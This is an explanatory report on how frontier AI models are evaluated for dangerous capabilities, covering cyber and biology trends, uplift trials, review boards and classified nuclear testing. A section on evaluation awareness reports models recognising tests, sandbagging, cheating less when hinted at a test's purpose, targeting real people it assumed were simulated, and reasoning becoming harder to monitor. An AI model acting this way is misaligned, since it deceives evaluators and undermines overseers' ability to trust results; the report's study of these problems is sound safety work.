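The most thorough option is to train the model further on similar tasks. This matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, because a skilled misuser could train them in the same way. Outside evaluators often can't do this training. AISI warns that it may be underestimating what models can do because it often lacks the access needed for further training, does not use the largest possible computing budget and does not always build a special set-up.

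Even testers with full access have only a few weeks, whereas users can keep finding better methods for as long as the model is available. A programme should therefore act before a model's measured ability reaches the threshold. The model may also change. AISI got stronger cyber results from a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than from the previous one, although both had the same name.

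Nobody has a reliable formula for how large this margin should be, which is partly why Anthropic gave up its fixed one. Past progress offers a rough guide. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, and it runs a full assessment every six months. At that pace, task length would grow about 2.4-fold between assessments, so the company should set its warning level at four-hour tasks. A company that releases open-weight models needs a larger margin, because it can't withdraw a model if somebody later finds a better way to use it.

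### What a run of failures can show

A failure proves much less than a success, because the model may have been unlucky or the testers may have given it the wrong tools.

Luck is the easier of these to deal with. Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, testers look for the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

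(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 30 straight failures, testers still can't rule out a success rate of nearly one in ten.

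For most of the results in its Trends Report, AISI ran each task ten times for each model. If a model fails all ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 26%, so a zero on a single task is very weak evidence that the model cannot do it. AISI averages over many tasks, which gives a firmer overall figure but can hide the result on the one task that matters most to a threat model.

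A bound of 1% may not be low enough either. Somebody who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore work out how many attempts the actor in the threat model could make before deciding how many to run. Three thousand attempts are feasible for a short question but rarely for a task that takes an agent many hours. To reduce computation, AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

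The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. If a model misreads an instruction the same way every time, 300 failures are hardly more informative than one. The bound also applies only to the elicitation used. Three hundred failures with a web browser don't bound the model's success rate with a browser and a programming environment, and another thousand attempts with the same poor set-up wouldn't either.

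A company that wants to rule out a capability needs more evidence than a low score. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which shows how to argue that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument is most convincing when the test is easier than the real attack and the model has every advantage, including good tools, a large budget and no safeguards. Thirty failures at the first step of a task are also more reassuring than thirty at the last, because a slightly better set-up might get the model past the last step.

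### Results in chemistry, biology and cyber

AISI's Trends Report contains results from two years of such tests. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (18 December 2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are developing. The report draws on research into more than 30 systems but does not name the models behind individual results.

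In early 2024 a model beat specialists with PhDs on the open-ended biology questions for the first time. By 2025 the best model scored about 61%, compared with 38% for the specialists. The lead was larger on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. Every frontier model that AISI was testing by then beat the specialists on these questions, and the best scored a little over 80%, compared with the specialists' 44%. In mid-2025 models also began to outperform specialists at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, which could be especially useful to a novice who doesn't know how to describe what has gone wrong.

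Models did less well on longer tasks. They began to write workable laboratory instructions in late 2024. On a biological design task, they could find the data they needed but still struggled to put it together correctly.

The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about 50% two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

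Those cyber figures were soon outdated. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate of improvement. The institute had estimated that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks in the set that take an expert eight hours or more. It also completed both simulated company networks the institute was then using.

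Other estimates are similar. The institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The exact rate is uncertain, but a programme that tests models only once a year will miss a lot of progress.

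Restricting access to the leading models gains little time. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### When models outscore the experts

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. The longest task in the institute's main cyber set would take an expert 12 hours, so a model that can do 12 hours' work gets the same score as one that can do a month's work.

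AISI has kept these tasks useful for tracking progress by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a trend. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The low limit is reasonable for comparing models from different years, but a company would be making a serious mistake if it used that limit to decide whether a model was safe to release.

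The natural response is to write harder tests, and the institute is developing new simulated networks and adding active defences to make them more realistic. Building hard tasks and timing experts on them is slow, so there will be few such tasks, and success on a few tasks leaves the true success rate very uncertain. If the six longest cyber tasks were a random sample of similar work, solving all six would still be compatible with a true success rate of only 61%, by the same reasoning as the upper bound.

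In chemistry and biology, harder questions may be less useful. Once a model gives better advice than specialists do, a higher score won't show whether a novice can follow it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers either add safeguards as a precaution or test further if they find that a model can remove a bottleneck. The safest course is to do both, since a study with people could take months and the model may be ready for release before the study ends.

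A model's score above that of specialists on a test undermines one common reason for reassurance, that a would-be attacker could not get expert advice. But it doesn't make the model a better scientist than they are. Somebody with a PhD who gets 38% on questions from across biology may know far more than the model about one area, and has laboratory skills that no written test measures.

Saturated tests are still worth running because they take few resources to run and a sudden drop in score is suspicious. The drop could mean that a tool has broken, that the model is refusing more often, or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

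### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The finding is part of the research that the institute published on 2 December 2026 with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

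The 96% figure mainly undermines alignment evaluations, which test propensity, or how a model chooses to behave. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, testers learn little about what it would do elsewhere. Capability tests are less vulnerable, because knowing about a test doesn't enable a model to do something beyond its ability. A high score is still evidence of capability, provided the model didn't cheat, but a low score becomes harder to trust because the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

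The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no signs of unprompted sandbagging, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied largely on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and it covered models that are now at least a year old.

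*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in ordinary use. Surprisingly, the models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one.

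The other study seems to contradict this, but both results are consistent with the idea that a model's guess about what testers want matters more than its knowledge that they are watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, and the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. However, the line mentioned that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which is a strong hint about its purpose. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

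If that idea is right, hiding every sign of a test may matter less than checking what the model thinks the test is for. Evaluators have several other ways to respond:

- They can compare results with real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap directly.
- They can compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones of similar difficulty. A model that does well on the harmless tasks and badly on the dangerous ones may be refusing or sandbagging.
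- They can train the model further on similar tasks, so that it has a reason to do its best.
- They can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. AISI found that software for reading internal activity worked well on small models, but that both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Part of the difficulty may be telling a deliberate failure from an honest mistake.
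- They can count bad behaviour even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend this after an incident in which the model targeted real people during a test. It often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were simulated.

Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest of these checks to apply widely, but it may not stay dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. If a future model mentioned tests in far fewer than 96% of cases, that would not by itself be good news, because the model might simply have stopped writing the thought down.

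## Studies with human participants and the boards that approve them

A model can outscore specialists on written tests but be little help to a novice who can't follow its advice. Researchers test whether a model helps people by running an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools.

### How an uplift trial works

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices teach themselves biology techniques in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks. About half had help from the leading AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call it the largest and longest trial of its kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

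Researchers start by choosing a proxy task, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those used in making a weapon. Active Site set five exercises that together resembled the work of producing a virus, using low-risk materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that the model has room to help. But if almost nobody can complete it with AI either, the trial reveals little. A proxy may also be a poor guide to the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones, although nobody can check the results against real weapon-making.

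Active Site recruited adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) invited more than 7,000 people to take part in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, and ended up with 527 after screening. They wanted people with a little scientific education, who could plausibly act on a model's guidance but couldn't manage without it.

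The researchers then assign people to groups at random, so that any differences in talent or motivation between the groups are due to chance. In Active Site's study, an independent statistician did this using a public source of random numbers. One group of 77 people had the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends also testing the model alone to show whether the people contribute anything.

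Participants know whether they have access to a model, but the people who score their work shouldn't know which participants did. Active Site's volunteers submitted samples under coded names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on. In the Amazon study, staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from written plans before experts read them.

Finally, the researchers analyse the results according to a plan that they fixed before learning who had the model, so they can't search through many outcomes for one that happens to look impressive. Active Site's main comparison also counted everyone assigned to a group, including the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Excluding them would distort the comparison if discouraged people dropped out of one group more often than the other.

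### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a school gives 75 pupils a search engine, gives another 75 both a search engine and a chatbot, and asks them all to forge a sick note. Five pupils in the first group and nine in the second fool the secretary. The success rates are 6.7% and 12%, so the chatbot group's rate is 1.8 times as high, or 5.3 percentage points higher.

An 80% improvement sounds alarming, but it rests on four extra pupils. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, is roughly

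5.33 ± 1.96 × √(6.67 × 93.33/75 + 12 × 88/75),

or about −4 to 15 points. The chatbot may have made the pupils slightly worse at forgery, or much better.

If the true success rates really are 6.7% and 12%, the number of pupils needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power") is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (6.67 × 93.33 + 12 × 88) / 5.33²,

or about 460. With 75 in each group, the school had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

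*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That would take about 770 people per group. But the paper also recommends planning for the smallest effect that matters for safety, and if that were a fivefold improvement, the example it gives, about 52 people per group would be enough. A trial of 150 people can therefore detect a very large effect but can't measure a modest one. Whether 150 is enough depends on how much uplift a company would tolerate, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for weapons don't settle that amount because they refer only to "meaningful" or "significant" help.

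Active Site chose the sample size for its trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the main sequence of tasks. Only about 6% of all participants did, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on recording how people use a model and where they get stuck. These observations are valuable, especially for designing safeguards. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect could be, which it can't learn from observing ten volunteers, however closely.

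### What the biology trials found

In 2024 OpenAI and the research institute RAND published trials of models from 2023, and neither found a significant effect. Companies then ran few trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial. More trials appeared in 2026, including *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices on computer-based problems.

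| Trial | Participants and task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 experts and students; written research tasks | Model group scored 1.15 times as high | Not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams; written plans | Model group scored 0.94 times as high | Not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group; written plans | 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.7 times with Claude Sonnet 4 | Significant only for Opus 4 |
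| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices; laboratory | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt with the model, 1 of 5 without | Too small to test |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices; laboratory | 5.2% completed the main sequence with models, 6.6% without | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices; computer-based problems | Accuracy above 17% with models, about 5% without | Odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
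| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts, about a quarter of them in biology; written plans | No material uplift in biology | Counted only significant gains of at least 10% of the scale |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with PhDs; written protocols | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview significantly better than internet only; 6 to 12 people per group |

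In the Active Site study, four people with models and five without completed the main sequence, far too few to distinguish a small effect from none. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models of mid-2025 most likely gave novices modest help. They could have doubled the chance of success on a typical task, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely.

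The volunteers' experience suggests why the models helped only modestly. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a physical skill is easier to copy from video than to learn from text. Those who used the models most did no better than the others at growing cells, the only task common enough to analyse this way. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners were unlikely to notice.

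On computer-based problems, models of the same generation helped much more. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison. Their headline claim that the model group was "4.16× more accurate" overstates the result, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, still a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the claim and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That seems plausible, although the two studies also used different people and tasks.

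In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the model group's advantage unexpectedly disappeared. Much of the benefit in the other tests may therefore have come from finding the right source. But this is only weak evidence, because the test had other faults, including missing instructions.

The Amazon study found material uplift in only one of four areas, radiological weapons. After the company added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. In biology, experts judged 19% of the model's conversations to be as good as teaching by a specialist, but participants' plans didn't improve enough to count as material uplift. An improvement counted only if it was large and remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, both for people who wrote a plan with the model and for people who used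 it to revise one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that such corrections can hide real risks. This rule helps avoid false alarms, but missing a real risk is the more serious error here.

Anthropic's trials involve far fewer but more skilled participants. In April 2026, biologists using Mythos Preview wrote better protocols than those using Opus 4.6, but none wrote a complete one. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better because it had four days instead of three, or by chance, since the groups were small.

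In June, Anthropic tried a harmless exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which pairs of biologists and AI experts planned how to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams with one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. Because every team had the model, these exercises don't measure uplift. But they suggest that AI can make up for much of the difference between a general biologist and a specialist, which is close to what Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers.

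Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the capability frontier. That is reasonable for any one model, as long as small gains don't build up unmeasured over several releases.

### Who approves a trial

A trial like Active Site's can harm the volunteers, the people working in the laboratory, or the public, and a different body considers the risk to each group.

An ethics board checks that volunteers understand what they are agreeing to, can leave without penalty and face only reasonable risks. Advarra, a commercial board, approved Active Site's protocol and all its amendments. Written exercises need the same attention. In the Amazon study, volunteers spent up to ten hours over two sessions planning an attack from the point of view of a violent extremist whose life story they had read. A board would want to know what support the researchers offered to anyone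 who found this distressing, and who could link volunteers' names to their plans. Gupta and colleagues don't mention an ethics review, though one may have taken place.

A biosafety committee reviews the laboratory work, including the organisms, the equipment and what could happen when a beginner makes a mistake. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task must remain safe however badly a participant performs it. They would rule out ingredients that are harmless alone but hazardous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

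Dual-use review assesses whether the research, or its publication, could help an attacker. Active Site assigned this review to an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which had to authorise publication. The board was not fully independent, because two funders each had a representative on it. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. Zhang and colleagues argued in their own paper that hiding the results would leave governments unprepared, and they left out operational details. Their argument is good, but researchers who want to publish are not the best people to judge it.

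In the United States, whether these reviews are compulsory depends largely on who funds the research. The Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on human subjects, covers research that the government conducts or funds. Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose study had approval from the Los Alamos board, note that other research may not need formal review. The National Institutes of Health similarly requires institutions to have a biosafety committee if they take its money for work with engineered genetic material.

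The federal policy on dual-use biology also works mainly through funding. Under the version the White House issued in May 2024, scientists must tell their institution if work with listed pathogens or toxins could have certain dangerous results, such as making a disease spread more easily. The institution and the funding agency then agree on precautions. Research that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential needs further review by the federal department. The policy encourages oversight of purely computational research but does not require it.

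On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and the office missed the deadline. An American team should therefore ask its funding agency which rules apply before starting work.

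British biosafety law depends less on how a laboratory is funded. Any laboratory, public or private, that works with genetically modified organisms must assess the risks and take advice from a safety committee. For dual-use questions, Britain relies more on funders such as the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, which ask applicants to consider how others could misuse their work. The AI Security Institute decides for itself which of its results are too sensitive to publish.

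AI companies usually leave such decisions to their own safety committees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of twelve companies largely lacked independent oversight.

### What the boards can miss

A test can comply with all of these rules without anyone considering whether it might endanger the public.

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher collects information, so a test of a model working alone has no human subjects. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a common laboratory procedure 79-fold. Because that test measured the model's performance, an ethics board might have had nothing to review. Experts who probe a model may also fall outside the definition if the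 researchers record only what the model does.

This gap is likely to grow as models come to need less human help, because companies will have less reason to recruit participants and ethics boards will review fewer of the tests that matter most. In Anthropic's April trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

Even when a board reviews a study, harm to society is mostly outside its remit. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. This limit is sensible because a board that could block a study over what others might do with the findings could also block findings that were merely unwelcome. Board members are also more likely to know about consent procedures than about weapons.

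Using harmless proxies creates another gap. A trial with low-risk materials may still produce a sensitive finding, for instance that a particular model gets beginners past a step that usually stops them. A biosafety committee will rightly conclude that the trial is safe, and its materials keep it off the government's list for dual-use review.

### Remedies and the cost of delay

The simplest remedy is to seek review even when no law requires it, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. But further review by an ethics board won't help if none of its members can judge the danger. Researchers could add a panel like Active Site's advisory board, preferably without funders, and have it review every dangerous capability test, including those without participants or hazardous materials.

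Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is one precedent for reviewing harm to society separately. It makes some research grants conditional on a plan for limiting such harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI institutes keep confidential registers of planned uplift studies and arrange an independent review of their methods before they begin. Confidential registration would let reviewers see sensitive details that researchers can't publish, although the proposal is mainly about the quality of the studies.

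One objection to more review is that it will delay urgent tests. Uplift trials are already slow. Active Site finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time all three developers had released newer models. If a company suspects that a model it is about to release is dangerous, waiting for a committee's approval could leave it with less evidence when it decides whether to go ahead.

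Reviewers can avoid much of this delay by approving a standard protocol once and allowing researchers to substitute new models. Active Site did something similar within its trial, giving volunteers access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as they came out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also suggests using cheap automated tests to predict uplift, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. That could eventually save time, but so far there are too few comparable trials to show which automated scores predict uplift.

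If an urgent test has no human participants, a company could run it privately under rules that a panel has already approved, then return to the panel before sharing the results more widely. A new kind of human trial should have a full review first, since the review adds only a few weeks to a study that takes months to plan and run.

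## What experts with security clearances do

Some tests need experts with security clearances. A company can hire a virologist to test how much its model understands about virology, but the people best able to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons work with state secrets. Most of them would commit a crime if they explained their judgement to the company's engineers.

### Why some tests have to be secret

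Suppose the local doctors print sick notes on paper with a faint watermark, and only they and the school secretary know about it. A teacher testing the chatbot might ignore its advice on where to buy paper, although that is the most useful part of the answer. The secretary would notice, but couldn't put a question about the watermark in the test without revealing the secret to everyone who read it. Even announcing the score could tell pupils too much, because if they heard that the chatbot had got the important question right, they would know to search its answers for the secret.

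Secrecy complicates tests of a model's weapons knowledge. Sometimes the correct answer is classified, or the answer is public but its importance is secret. Officials can also classify a collection of public facts, because the selection shows a reader which ones matter. Language models are good at collecting scattered facts, so a model might produce a classified idea even if its training data contains no secret documents.

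When an AI company tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, it can't ask an official whether the model's answer is right. American officials generally refuse to say whether a published claim about nuclear weapons is accurate, since confirming a correct guess gives away the secret. A cleared expert can mark the answer in a secure facility because the model, the questions and the marks all stay inside.

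Most of the developer's staff can't see the records of a classified test, so they can't check why the model failed. Testers who know a lot about weapons but little about language models may report a low score that the developer's engineers could easily have corrected. A classified test therefore needs a cleared AI engineer as well as weapons specialists.

### Clearances and secure rooms

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets three classification levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Britain's levels are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. A person's clearance determines which levels of information they can normally see.

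| Country | Clearance | What the holder can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Secret | Information up to Secret |
| United States | Top Secret | Information up to Top Secret |
| United States (Energy Department) | L | Less sensitive nuclear weapons information |
| United States (Energy Department) | Q | Nuclear weapons information up to Top Secret |
| Britain | Security Check (SC) | SECRET regularly; TOP SECRET occasionally, under supervision |
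| Britain | Developed Vetting (DV) | TOP SECRET regularly |

To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a "need-to-know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. A submarine engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read test questions about biological weapons. Agencies restrict some intelligence further, to people they have briefed on a specific programme.

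Officials also have to approve the place and the computers used for classified work. The most sensitive American intelligence stays in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room built to resist eavesdropping, where people normally have to leave their phones outside. Companies that store classified material on their own premises need a facility clearance, and Britain has a similar scheme. A model can't be run on classified questions in an ordinary commercial cloud. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for Secret nuclear weapons information, which it set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). Top Secret questions would need a system approved for that level.

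Under American law, information on most subjects becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless officials declassify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government has argued that the rule covers even what private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so higher courts never settled whether the rule is constitutional. If a chatbot derived Restricted Data on a company's ordinary servers, the company's legal position would be just as unclear.

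Britain has no general "born secret" rule. It relies on ordinary classification, official secrets laws and some narrower prohibitions, including one on disclosing information about uranium enrichment. It must also protect the nuclear secrets that the United States shares under a 1958 agreement, so a British expert may need American consent before passing on a conclusion based on those secrets.

### The expert's tasks

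A cleared expert can contribute at almost every stage of a test:

1. Inform the threat model. The expert knows which steps have held up real weapons programmes, and can warn a company that it is worrying about an easy step and ignoring a hard one.
2. Write or check questions. Some questions have to stay classified. For others, the expert can write a harmless substitute that needs the same skill, or confirm that an outsider's question is relevant.
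3. Probe the model. In a secure facility the expert can follow up with classified hints, for instance to see whether the model recognises why a fact matters. Typing the same hint into a public chatbot would be a leak.
4. Judge the answers. The expert decides whether an answer is right, and whether it would help a real programme.
5. Turn the findings into guidance. The company's engineers have to be able to act on the result without learning the secret behind it.

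Experts have to judge how useful an answer would be to a particular group, as well as whether it is correct. Even an answer with several errors may point a well-equipped group in the right direction, and a group without suitable material may be unable to use a correct one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a scale for such judgements in biology and chemistry, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0. With only one chemist, Anthropic would not have learned that experts disagreed so widely. Clearance requirements make panels smaller, so classified tests are more likely to miss such disagreements.

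Experts can also overestimate how much a model would help someone else. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. An expert who steers the model away from a bad idea may give it credit for the better plan that follows. As a precaution, the expert can also grade conversations between the model and people who resemble the actor in the threat model.

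Writing the guidance requires a different compromise. The secretary can't tell the school to watch for pupils asking about watermarks, but could recommend flagging any conversation about doctors' stationery. Because this advice is broader than the secret, it protects the secret but will also flag innocent conversations. Experts normally can't decide by themselves what is safe to release, so an official trained in the classification rules has to check the wording.

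### How NNSA tested Claude

Anthropic says its formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024. That April, NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to develop nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so the public could already use it during at least some of the testing.

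Anthropic published no findings and probably knew few of the details. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself and that NNSA gave it only "high-level metrics and guidance". The company relied on the agency to test its models and to tell it what to fix.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that could help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that automatically labels conversations.

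NNSA couldn't share classified examples, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these using examples from NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

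The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. It missed the other 5.2% of the concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described these as benign conversations that the classifier had flagged, but Axios later corrected the story.

The published percentages also imply the test's mix of prompts. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all the labels. About 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) must therefore have been concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 were benign. With no false alarms on 80 benign prompts, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3.7%, by the same calculation as for a model that fails every attempt. The score may also be too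 high, because Anthropic had refined the classifier in response to earlier results. New prompts written by people who had not seen the classifier's mistakes would have been a stricter test.

### Why false alarms matter

A false-alarm rate of 3.7% would be too high in real use, where hardly any conversations are concerning, compared with three-quarters in the test. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are concerning, and that the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real, even though it classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

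| False-alarm rate | Benign conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 or 10 | 100% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 0.9% |
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 9 or 10 | About 0.03% |

The result of Anthropic's test is consistent with every row of this table. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have had to run the classifier on about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Such prompts are easy to generate and require no secret information, so a larger test would have been feasible.

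When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, there were false alarms. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified the ones about the news as harmless.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms in the 0.1% example and kept 95% of the real cases, about 10 benign and 9 concerning conversations would remain, few enough for a person to read. If a company instead blocked users based on the first label, it would wrongly block about 1,000 people, many of them probably students or journalists, for every 9 or 10 it had reason to stop.

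Anthropic also reported that the classifier had caught the company's own red teamers, who were deliberately entering concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real conversations and would struggle to calculate one, because nobody knows how many concerning conversations the classifier missed.

### Doubts about the nuclear work

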